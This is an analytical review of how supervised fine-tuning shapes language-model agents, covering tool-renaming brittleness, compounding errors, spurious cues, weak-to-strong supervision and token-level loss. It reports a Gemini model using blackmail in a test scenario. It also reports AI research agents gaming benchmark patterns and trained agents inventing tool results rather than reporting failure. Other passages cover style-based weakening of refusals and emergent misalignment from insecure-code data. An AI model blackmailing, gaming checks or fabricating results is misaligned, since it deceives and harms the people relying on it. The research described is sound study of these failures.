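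An agent that scores near 1 may still depend on the old names. AgentLM-14B scored 1.00 on WebShop, even though renaming had almost wiped out its performance there. The familiar names in the prompt may have been enough to get it started, after which it used both the old and new names. The formula also gives 1 for a task in which the agent makes no recognised call.

### Does longer training help?

Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through AgentLM's training data and tested it after each pass. On database questions, early training raised the score with the original names, lowered it with the new names and increased Interface Reliance. Later, the score with the new names recovered and Interface Reliance fell slightly. A developer who watched only the score with the original names could stop training when the agent was most brittle.

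The recovery was weaker on Linux terminal tasks, where it appeared mainly with meaningless labels. Gu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is harder to overcome when labels are meaningless, but the terminal result suggests the opposite. On SciWorld, neither Qwen3-8B nor Gemma 3 4B closed the gap in eight passes.

They explain the differences between environments by how much an agent has to learn at once. SciWorld has 26 actions and ALFWorld has 13, so an agent sees fewer examples of each action and falls back on memorising strings. SQL tasks, with one action and 3,000 trajectories, showed little damage. But the number of actions can't explain everything, because WebShop has only two and produced the worst collapse. AgentBench supplied 351 WebShop trajectories and AgentGym supplied 3,930, and the AgentGym models did far better. This suggests the number of examples per action matters, but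 the two groups also started from different base models.

### The Agent-FLAN exception

In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected that agents learn less of a trajectory's content because they are learning its format. When they trained on trajectories in a fixed template, the loss on the format quickly fell to 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54. They rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversations, kept a small number of examples that asked for particular formats, and added examples in which the agent should not call a tool.

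This raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on unfamiliar tasks to 41.7, compared with 38.2 for the earlier method behind AgentLM. In a separate test of tool use, halving the number of format-following examples slightly improved the score, while halving the number of reasoning examples lowered it by about a point.

Gu and colleagues found that Agent-FLAN was often less sensitive to new names than the AgentLM models. On database questions, it scored 28.3 with the original names, 29.3 with synonyms and 26.3 with meaningless labels. They call this a correlation because they did not test which part of the training made the difference.

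The case for Agent-FLAN is weaker than it first appears. Its WebShop score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 when synonyms replaced the original names, and to 0 when meaningless labels did. In two other environments it scored 2.5 or less even with the original names, so its score could barely fall. AgentLM-7B, which was trained from the same Llama 2 model, was just as robust to the changes on the database questions and on web browsing.

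### Changing what the tools do

Renaming tools tests only one kind of interface change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox where they could also change the tools' descriptions, replies and order of use. It has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. Random strings replace the places' real names and phone numbers so that a model cannot answer from memory. A typical question gives a place's phone number and asks for its location, which takes one call to find the name and another to find the coordinates.

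The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with RL, using 6,050 training samples and similar amounts of computation. They tested both on 880 questions about places that were not in the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training. For most rows, the researchers changed one of three tools at a time and averaged the three results.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL |
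|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym as name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random string as name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, changed description | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool fails, another tool would work | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Tool fails, error message names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Inverted order of tools | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

Many questions did not need the changed tool, so these averages understate the drop in accuracy on those that did. After a change as small as renaming "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name", the SFT agent's accuracy fell to 66.9%, while the RL agent's stayed at 90.9%.

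In the test with changed descriptions, a tool kept its familiar name, but a new tool took over its old job. The distance calculator, for example, returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, yet agents that chose tools by name still called it. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found a different weakness in a recent model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description hurt the model's performance more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one. The model apparently relied on descriptions, so it is vulnerable when they are wrong.

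The SFT agent sometimes repeated new information correctly but did not act on it. In one case, the description of a ticket-price tool gave a new discount rate of 0.1. The agent wrote "18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0", but the correct answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2, the rate for child tickets in the training data, gives 94.

Lv and colleagues conclude that the SFT agent grew more brittle as training went on, but their detailed results do not fit this conclusion well. Between training steps 200 and 800, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 49.8% with changed descriptions and from 48.6% to 65.2% with random names. This pattern is closer to the late recovery that Gu and colleagues saw on database questions.

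The RL agent also had serious weaknesses. In the training data, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. When the researchers reversed this cycle and described the new order in the prompt, the RL agent lost 48 points, slightly more than the SFT agent. Both agents often planned their calls as if the old order still held.

Both agents also rarely reported that a task was impossible. When the distance tool failed and no alternative existed, the SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as though the tool had returned it. The RL agent detected that the tool was unavailable, then gave an assumed distance of 10,000 metres as its answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed on the assumption that every problem had a solution, so giving up was never rewarded. SFT also reduced refusals, from 12.2% of these tasks in the untrained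 model to 0.2%.

A sandbox this simple may exaggerate some failures. To check this, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a commercial driving-distance service, retrained both agents, and saw the same patterns.

### How one error leads to another

When an agent issues an old command that no longer works, it gets an error message. Successful demonstrations may contain few or no such messages, so the agent has learned little about what to do next. One mistake can then lead to more, a known problem with behaviour cloning.

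A simple calculation shows why long tasks suffer most. Suppose an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of making one at the next step. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps then spoils $T - t + 1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

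With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.55 wrong steps in a task of 10 steps and 8.2 in a task of 40. An agent that always recovered at once would take $\varepsilon T$ wrong steps, or 0.1 in the shorter task and 0.4 in the longer one. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same contrast from earlier work on imitation learning. In the worst case, errors grow with the square of a task's length when the student trains only on situations the teacher reaches, but in proportion to length when it also trains on situations it reaches itself.

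Language agents are particularly prone to drifting from their teacher's behavior, because each step depends on everything the agent has already written as well as on the state of the environment. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. They used a text-embedding model to compare the trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with those of two students trained to imitate it. The distance between teacher and student dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The test covered only ten bugs, and a different trajectory is not necessarily a worse one, but the students clearly diverged from the teacher.

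Compounding error also helps explain why renaming did little damage in some environments. Gu and colleagues point out that agents in the SQL tasks usually make one call and receive a result, so a mistake can't affect later steps.

### Showing agents what to do when things go wrong

If the trouble comes from situations missing from the demonstrations, adding those situations should help. Lauffer and colleagues had a student start each task and a teacher take over at a random point, then trained the student on the teacher's part of the successful attempts. A 32-billion-parameter student already trained on some teacher trajectories fixed 31.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. It reached 36.0% after training on another 3,000 complete teacher trajectories, and 40.0% when takeovers made up about a third of a similar total.

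The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers also trained the student on its own part of these records, which left the student at 31.8%. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) warns that a teacher's guidance can become unreliable when the teacher has to continue from situations that only a student would get into.

Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the training data with altered trajectories, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. Some contained an unexpected reply from a tool, followed by a sensible correction. Others contained an error that made the task impossible, followed by a refusal. The rest had reworded tool names and descriptions.

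When a tool's description changed, the agent lost 50.4% of its original accuracy on the tool where it did worst after ordinary SFT, compared with 4.1% after training on the altered data. The altered data also reduced the loss from 45.3% to 5.3% when an error message named a replacement tool, and raised the share of impossible tasks that the agent refused from 0.2% to 99.6%. The agent still completed most tasks in which a message pointed to another tool, so it had not simply learned to give up after any error.

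Each kind of change to the training data mainly fixed the corresponding failure. Adding only trajectories with refusals brought the refusal rate to 99.2% but left most of the other losses. The agent may have learned several specific responses rather than a general habit of reading what its tools return. Reworded names had a wider effect. On their own, they cut the loss from changed descriptions to 14.9%, even though the researchers had generated the new wording without using the kinds of change in the test.

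Both SFT and RL did worst on the test that inverted the order of the tools, and it is unclear whether the method helps there. Lv and colleagues report that it reduced the performance loss from 28.0% to 9.8%, but the figures they give for ordinary SFT match their results for a different test, which moved the same kind of task from looking up places to medical registration.

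## Which accidental patterns in the training data does fine-tuning amplify?

SFT raises the probability of everything in the demonstrations, including the parts that have nothing to do with why an answer is right. For example, agents trained on trajectories keep using a tool's old name because every demonstration used it. Models can also learn to repeat a word that most answers contain, a tone that all the examples share, or a mistake that the labeller makes consistently.

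### How a cue becomes a rule

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions about short passages. All the answers are correct, and 900 of them mention a year that the question didn't ask for. Nothing in the questions predicts which answers will mention one. If we treat adding a year as a single choice that the model makes with probability $q$, the average penalty for that choice is

$$-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q).$$

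A model that adds a year 10% of the time has a penalty of 2.08. The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when the model adds a year 90% of the time ($q = 0.9$), so training pushes it to add years as often as the demonstrations do. The program that generates the text can then exaggerate the habit. If the program always picks the most likely option, the model will add a year to every answer, even when the passage contains no date and the model has to invent one.

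A cue in the question can do more harm, because the model may use it instead of doing the task. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions ambiance and no negative review does. A model could label all of them correctly by judging the reviewer's opinion or by only checking for mentions of ambiance, which is easier to learn. The trained model did learn to predict a positive opinion when a review mentioned ambiance. A model that relied on this cue alone would fail on all 4,279 test reviews that break the pattern. If 10% of the training reviews had also broken it, the shortcut would have failed on about 400 of them and training could have corrected it, but a narrow dataset may contain no such exceptions.

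### What happened when researchers planted cues

Shuieh and colleagues planted patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), two preference-based methods that also learn from bad answers. Unlike DPO, which uses pairs of answers, KTO uses single answers marked good or bad. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

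| Task and planted pattern | SFT, 10% | SFT, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% | KTO, 10% | KTO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: solution contains "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics: answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Passages: answer contains a date | 39.9 | 42.3 | 31.1 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Passages: answer comes from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
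| Passages: answer is "no answer" | 46.5 | 10.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

Irrelevant words and dates barely affected accuracy, which is unsurprising because an answer with an unnecessary date can still be right. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the models reproduced these patterns. SFT did far worse when the pattern replaced the answer, as when most of the training answers were "no answer".

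Restricting mathematical answers to small numbers did not hurt SFT, and accuracy rose by about 10 points. The researchers kept the answers small by adding an instruction to the question, such as dividing the result by 20. The training solutions therefore still contained ordinary arithmetic, which may be why the models did not simply learn to guess small numbers.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference-based methods can be more robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger on questions about passages. But the training settings make this comparison hard to interpret. SFT made three passes through the data and DPO made one, and SFT's step size was about seven times as large. DPO's scores in the table never moved by more than 2.5 points, perhaps because its models had changed less in training. The study also gives no results for clean data or for the untrained models, so we cannot tell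 how much harm the 10% condition did.

Models can also learn accidental patterns during RL. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers added a marker resembling a web index entry to factual questions while an agent was learning to search. When the marker later appeared in GSM8K mathematics problems, the paper's measure of needless searches rose by 39.2 points. Markers suggesting code, added to the mathematics training problems, had almost no effect on a test of factual questions. During training, the agent had improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics, so an agent may learn a cue mainly on tasks where training is changing its behaviour.

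Grammar can also act as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own grammatical template. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the facts correctly with the familiar wording. It still completed 90% when the researchers replaced key words with antonyms, but only 51% when they used a template from another kind of fact.

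This is weaker evidence that grammar overrides meaning than it appears, because the sentences were deliberately vague. Each one said only that two things were related, so the template was often the best clue to which fact the researchers wanted. Grammar alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to 22% when random words filled the familiar template. Existing models varied in their sensitivity to templates. On a test of logical inference, changing the template lowered OLMo-2-7B's score by 15 points and Llama 4 Maverick's by 3.

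### Keywords, topics and methods in mathematics

In mathematics, models can react to a keyword instead of checking a condition, as when "tangent" led them to infer right angles that were not there. Peng and colleagues argue that the problem is what models memorise, not memorisation itself. They say that SFT on worked solutions leads models to memorise which theorem usually accompanies which words, without learning when the theorem applies or which objects it refers to.

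To test this, the researchers trained models on either ordinary worked solutions or theorems extracted from the same problems. Each theorem entry listed the conditions for using the theorem, counterexamples where those conditions fail, and the role of each object. They also wrote examples that chained several theorems together. The table covers two of their six text benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM1K, which tests basic arithmetic.

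| Model | MATH-500: before | Solutions | Theorems | GSM1K: before | Solutions | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 | 73.9 | 64.2 | 76.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 41.4 |

Across six benchmarks, training on solutions lowered 14 of the 18 scores, while training on theorems raised 17. However, the theorem entries also spelled out conditions and counterexamples that a solution usually leaves unstated, so the two datasets differed in content as well as arrangement. Misused theorems also don't easily explain the 17-point drop on basic arithmetic. Shorter working is another possible cause. On one cubic equation, the original model wrote 14 steps, but the model trained on solutions wrote only a few lines.

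The model trained on theorems found the correct roots of that equation, 3, 5 and 7, but its working was wrong. It expanded $(2x-10)^3$ with a term of $400x$ instead of $600x$, then wrote a factorisation that did not follow from the previous line. Its better scores therefore do not prove that it applied the rules correctly.

The evidence that SFT can pass on a method is stronger. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compared training problems that shared the test problems' topic with ones that shared their method. The first experiment used two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). The two methods were invariant reasoning, which means looking for a quantity that stays the same throughout a process, and double counting, which means counting one collection in two ways.

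To test performance on probability problems that call for invariants, the researchers trained one copy of a model on 450 combinatorics problems solved with invariants (same method) and another on 450 probability problems solved by double counting (same topic). They then rotated the roles so that every training set served once as the same-method set and once as the same-topic set. This ensured that the average difference could not be due to one training set being better overall. A second experiment repeated this with number theory and geometry and two other methods.

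Training on problems that shared a method with the test problems worked better than training on problems that shared a topic in all 40 combinations of five models and eight test sets. The average advantage was 10.8 points in the first experiment and 14.3 in the second, with individual gaps ranging from 0.8 to 35.5. In a single run of the first experiment for each model, increasing the training set from 150 to 450 problems raised the average gain from same-method training from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from same-topic training stayed at about 2.

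Similar wording in the questions cannot explain the advantage, because questions on the same topic looked more like the test questions. But Goudarzi and colleagues compared only the questions, while the models trained on solutions. Solutions that share a method probably also share stock phrases and an order of steps, which the models may have copied. If so, copying them helped, because it led to more correct answers on a different topic. SFT strengthens whatever the demonstrations have in common, which in this experiment included the method.

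### Refusals that depend on style

Style can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found that style patterns in harmful requests, such as asking for a list, made nearly all of the 36 models they tested easier to misuse. Fine-tuning a model on one style made it more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style. A likely reason is that the training examples pair the style with helpful answers and never with refusals.

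The researchers reduced the problem by adding a small amount of safety training data in the same styles as the rest of the data. This preserved safety better than the other defences they tried, across three models and two real instruction datasets. The added examples break the link between a style and compliance. Safety can weaken even without a matching style, since training on long mathematical traces can also make models refuse less.

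### Copying a weak supervisor's mistakes

A supervisor's mistakes can also form a pattern that the student learns. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how much of the difference between the two models the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

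When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between that weaker model's score and the score GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. A student that only matched its supervisor would recover none of this gap, so GPT-4 did not simply copy its supervisor.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. The researchers attribute the fall to the student learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

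Researchers have since proposed several explanations for how a student can surpass its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training constrains it more heavily, or training stops before it absorbs the errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse what the student absorbs. For a simple kind of linear student, they show that the expected squared error is

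$$R = A + \lVert Pe \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have with perfect labels, $e$ is the supervisor's error, and $P$ keeps only the part of that error that the student can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives these results if $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's error has parts of size 1 and 4, only one of which the student can represent. A supervisor with fewer errors can therefore be a worse teacher if the student can represent more of them.

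Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data, however plentiful, cannot always show whether a supervisor will help. They construct two cases with identical unlabelled data and the same supervisor. Training on the supervisor's labels produces a student that is better than the supervisor in one case and worse in the other. A small number of correct labels can show which case applies. Their proofs do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear.

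*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts which of the weak teacher's labels are reliable. The method then fine-tunes the student only on those labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for training a model to judge chat replies, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and found a method that recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model.

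The agents also exploited accidental patterns in the tests. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers disqualified such entries.

### Traits that survive filtering

An informal study on the Alignment Forum by Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that removing the training examples that show a bad habit often fails to remove the habit. The team studied three traits of a Gemini model: it doubted that the year was really 2026, used blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

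To find the source of these traits, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of another model, Olmo 3. They kept the prompts the same but varied which model wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with Olmo's original training answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model had therefore picked up these two traits largely from the answers. Changing the model that wrote the answers had little effect on negative emotion, which depended on the prompts.

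The team then looked for the examples responsible and identified 734 of the 10,000 prompts where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing Gemini's answers to 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Using Gemini's answers for only these small groups, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to produce the traits.

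The team suggests that milder forms of the behaviour in the remaining answers may explain the effect. Alternatively, the model may infer from all its training data what kind of assistant it should be, then adopt that assistant's other traits. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. The blackmail result is harder to interpret than the date result, because training on Olmo's answers made the student slightly less likely to recognise the opportunity for blackmail.

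### What narrow data leaves undecided

Replacing the answer in a training example shows the model what to do instead, while deleting the example does not. Without any examples about dates, the loss no longer directly constrains how the model answers questions about dates, so its behaviour depends on the rest of the data and on what it learned in pretraining. This problem is much larger when the whole dataset is narrow. Two models that give the training examples the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently they behave on other inputs.

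A well-known example is a coding model that other researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics and personal advice. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this through the way the data was made. The instructions for generating the code asked for hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example combined the coding task with a malicious persona. They write the model's answers as a mixture over personas:

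$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $p$ a persona. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it does so for every prompt. In an earlier experiment, the same insecure code did not cause broad misbehaviour when the data presented it as educational, which supports the role of the persona. But the equation does not explain why the change should reach unrelated prompts, since a model that was malicious only when writing code would have fitted the training data just as well.

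Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a way to separate an unwanted property from the task during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model once, found the main direction in which its parameters had changed, and trained it again from the start while blocking changes in that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the harmful answers they had measured and kept 98% of its performance on the coding task. It also more than halved the political drift of a model trained on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The method assumes that the unwanted property affects training much more strongly than the task does, so it could miss a subtler one.

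Underspecification also matters for safety research. Researchers often use narrow fine-tuning to give a model a known flaw, such as a false belief, and then test whether their tools can find it. Such a model may behave strangely in ways its training never addressed, and a model trained on broader data may not have these side effects. The planted flaw can also be unnaturally easy to detect, because a model trained only on documents about one false fact may bring it up in loosely related conversations. Mixing the documents with ordinary training data makes the test more realistic.

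The experiments are still useful despite these limits, because customers of AI companies also fine-tune models on narrow datasets, so the resulting problems can occur in real products. Some of the effects also occur without narrow data. In Google DeepMind's study, the traits survived filtering in a model trained on thousands of varied prompts.

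## Why does the training objective reward copying style?

The SFT loss doesn't distinguish the tokens that make an answer correct from the rest, so a turn of phrase counts as much as the final number. In practice, the phrase can contribute more to the loss, because a student model predicts unfamiliar wording poorly.

### How style can make up most of the loss

Suppose a demonstration has 200 tokens. Most of them, 170, are routine, and the student already gives each a probability of 0.95. Another 25 belong to turns of phrase that the teacher uses and the student does not, and each has a probability of 0.05. The remaining 5 decide whether the answer is right, for example by naming a method or stating a result, and each has a probability of 0.3. The loss is

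$$170\,(-\ln 0.95) + 25\,(-\ln 0.05) + 5\,(-\ln 0.3) \approx 8.7 + 74.9 + 6.0 = 89.6.$$

The style tokens make up an eighth of the text but about 84% of the loss. If the student learned only the phrasing and raised the probability of each of those 25 tokens to 0.9, the loss would drop from 89.6 to 17.4, but the student would be no more likely to get the answer right.

The decisive tokens would then make up 35% of the remaining loss, up from 7%. The imbalance is therefore greatest at the start of training and shrinks as the student learns the style. This may be why, in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, formatting mistakes stopped falling before reasoning mistakes did.

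These numbers are invented, but some real training data has a similar shape. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a model that judges whether a text is safe. Each demonstration contains reasons the text might be safe, reasons it might be unsafe, a comparison of the two, and the verdict repeated in a structured block. According to the paper, the long reasoning and repeated formatting dilute the signal from the one-word verdict.

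The loss is only a rough guide to how much each token changes the model. A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the slope of the loss at one position as

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y].$$

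Here $\ell$ is the penalty at that position, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $p_v$ is its probability. The last term is 1 for the demonstrated token $y$ and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the penalty, so it raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to $p_v$.

| Tokens | Number | Probability | Loss | Share of loss | Upward push | Share of push |
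|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 170 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 10% | 8.5 | 24% |
| Unfamiliar style | 25 | 0.05 | 74.9 | 84% | 23.8 | 66% |
| Decisive | 5 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 7% | 3.5 | 10% |

By this measure, the style tokens' share falls to 66%. The push on one token can't exceed 1, so a style token gets only about a third more than a decisive one. Style dominates this example mainly because there are five times as many style tokens as decisive ones.

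Training pushes down good alternatives to the demonstrated word as well as bad ones. If the demonstration has "calculate" where the student would most likely write "determine", training pushes "determine" down harder than any other word, even though using it would leave the answer correct. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a demonstration is only one of many valid continuations, yet SFT trains the student towards certainty about every token in it.

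### Supervised fine-tuning written as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reach a similar conclusion by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. If an output $y$ for a prompt $x$ earns a reward $r(x, y)$, RL changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$ stands for the change in the parameters that makes $y$ more likely. The sum weights each possible output by how often the model writes it, so it is an average over the model's own attempts.

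SFT has a single demonstrated output $y^*$ and changes the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. Wu and colleagues first write this as a sum over all outputs in which only $y^*$ counts. They then multiply and divide each term by the model's own probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

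Comparing the two formulas shows that SFT amounts to RL with a reward of 1 if the output matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability the model assigns to the output. A correct answer in different words therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

The division removes the advantage that familiar outputs have in RL. Suppose the model would write the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts. Ordinary RL would reward it about that often. The SFT formula counts that one attempt 1,000 times, which exactly cancels its rarity. RL therefore mostly strengthens what the model already tends to write, while SFT pulls the model towards the demonstration however unlikely the model was to write it.

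Wu and colleagues argue that the division makes updates excessively large when the demonstration is unlikely, and that this is a main reason why SFT generalises less well than RL. The first claim needs a qualification, because the division acts on the slope of the probability, which for a single logit is $p(1-p)$ and so is also small when $p$ is small. Dividing this slope by $p$ gives the push of $1-p$ from the table. SFT does push hardest on the tokens that are least likely under the model, but the push on a logit never exceeds 1.

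The second claim does not follow from the derivation. The formula holds for every SFT run, including the one that produced DeepSeek's strong student models, so it cannot by itself explain why some runs fail. Wu and colleagues call the RL form a theoretical lens.

Wu and colleagues also measured how training changed token probabilities in the training data. SFT mainly raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens and hardly changed those of the most likely ones, as the formula predicts. They then trained with the reweighted loss that *The Quality-Utility Paradox* also used, which gives unlikely tokens less weight. This raised the probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others. The least likely tokens were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, and they infer that a model need not fit such tokens closely.

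The reweighted loss helped in mathematics but lowered the score on factual questions, presumably because some of the unlikely tokens there were the facts to be learned. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite change in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, giving unlikely tokens extra weight, and it mostly did worse than ordinary SFT in mathematics.

### A large loss does not have to mean style

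The invented example assumes that the unlikely tokens are mostly style. Yu and colleagues warn that loss and probability alone are poor ways to distinguish hard reasoning steps from noise. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* directly examines which tokens have a high loss in real reasoning traces.

The researchers collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only traces with correct final answers and trained separate copies of four base models on each set of traces. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

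| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The students fitted the DeepSeek-R1 traces much more closely than the gpt-oss traces, with the average loss per token settling at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6. Yet the students trained on gpt-oss traces scored higher in every case. Neither longer training nor letting three of the students write up to three times as much closed the gap. Loss measures how well a student predicts its teacher's text, and a low loss is a poor guide to how well the student solves problems.

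Much of the difference in loss came from routine tokens. In the DeepSeek-R1 traces, about 75% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 after Qwen3-8B trained on them. Adding 200 more routine tokens to the invented demonstration would lower its average loss from 0.45 to 0.25, even though the style tokens and decisive tokens would be as hard to predict as before.

The most frequent words among the 10% of tokens with the highest loss were those that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" in the DeepSeek-R1 traces and "Thus", "indeed" and "yields" in the gpt-oss traces. Training cut the average loss on a selection of these words from 3.5 to 1.5 for the DeepSeek-R1 traces and from 4.1 to 1.8 for the gpt-oss traces. Their typical probability therefore rose from about 3% to 22% for DeepSeek-R1 and from about 2% to 17% for gpt-oss.

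These words don't fit neatly into either of the invented categories. "Perhaps" is a habit of wording, but it also marks where the trace switches from one idea to another. It is hard to predict partly because a solver has several options at that point. A student that learns when its teacher writes "Perhaps" has learned one of the teacher's typical reasoning steps, which may or may not help, depending on the step.

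### Branching traces and convergent traces

To identify those moves, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, label every step in the traces. Steps that proposed a new idea made up 33.3% of the DeepSeek-R1 traces and 22.5% of the gpt-oss traces, while steps that continued the current idea made up 62.0% and 74.6%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 immediately followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. If each step depended only on the one before, DeepSeek-R1 would average 2.1 proposals in a row and gpt-oss 1.5.

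The students inherited this difference. On AIME 2024 problems, the Qwen3-8B student of DeepSeek-R1 was 12% more likely than the student of gpt-oss to follow one proposal with another, and sometimes returned to ideas it had abandoned.

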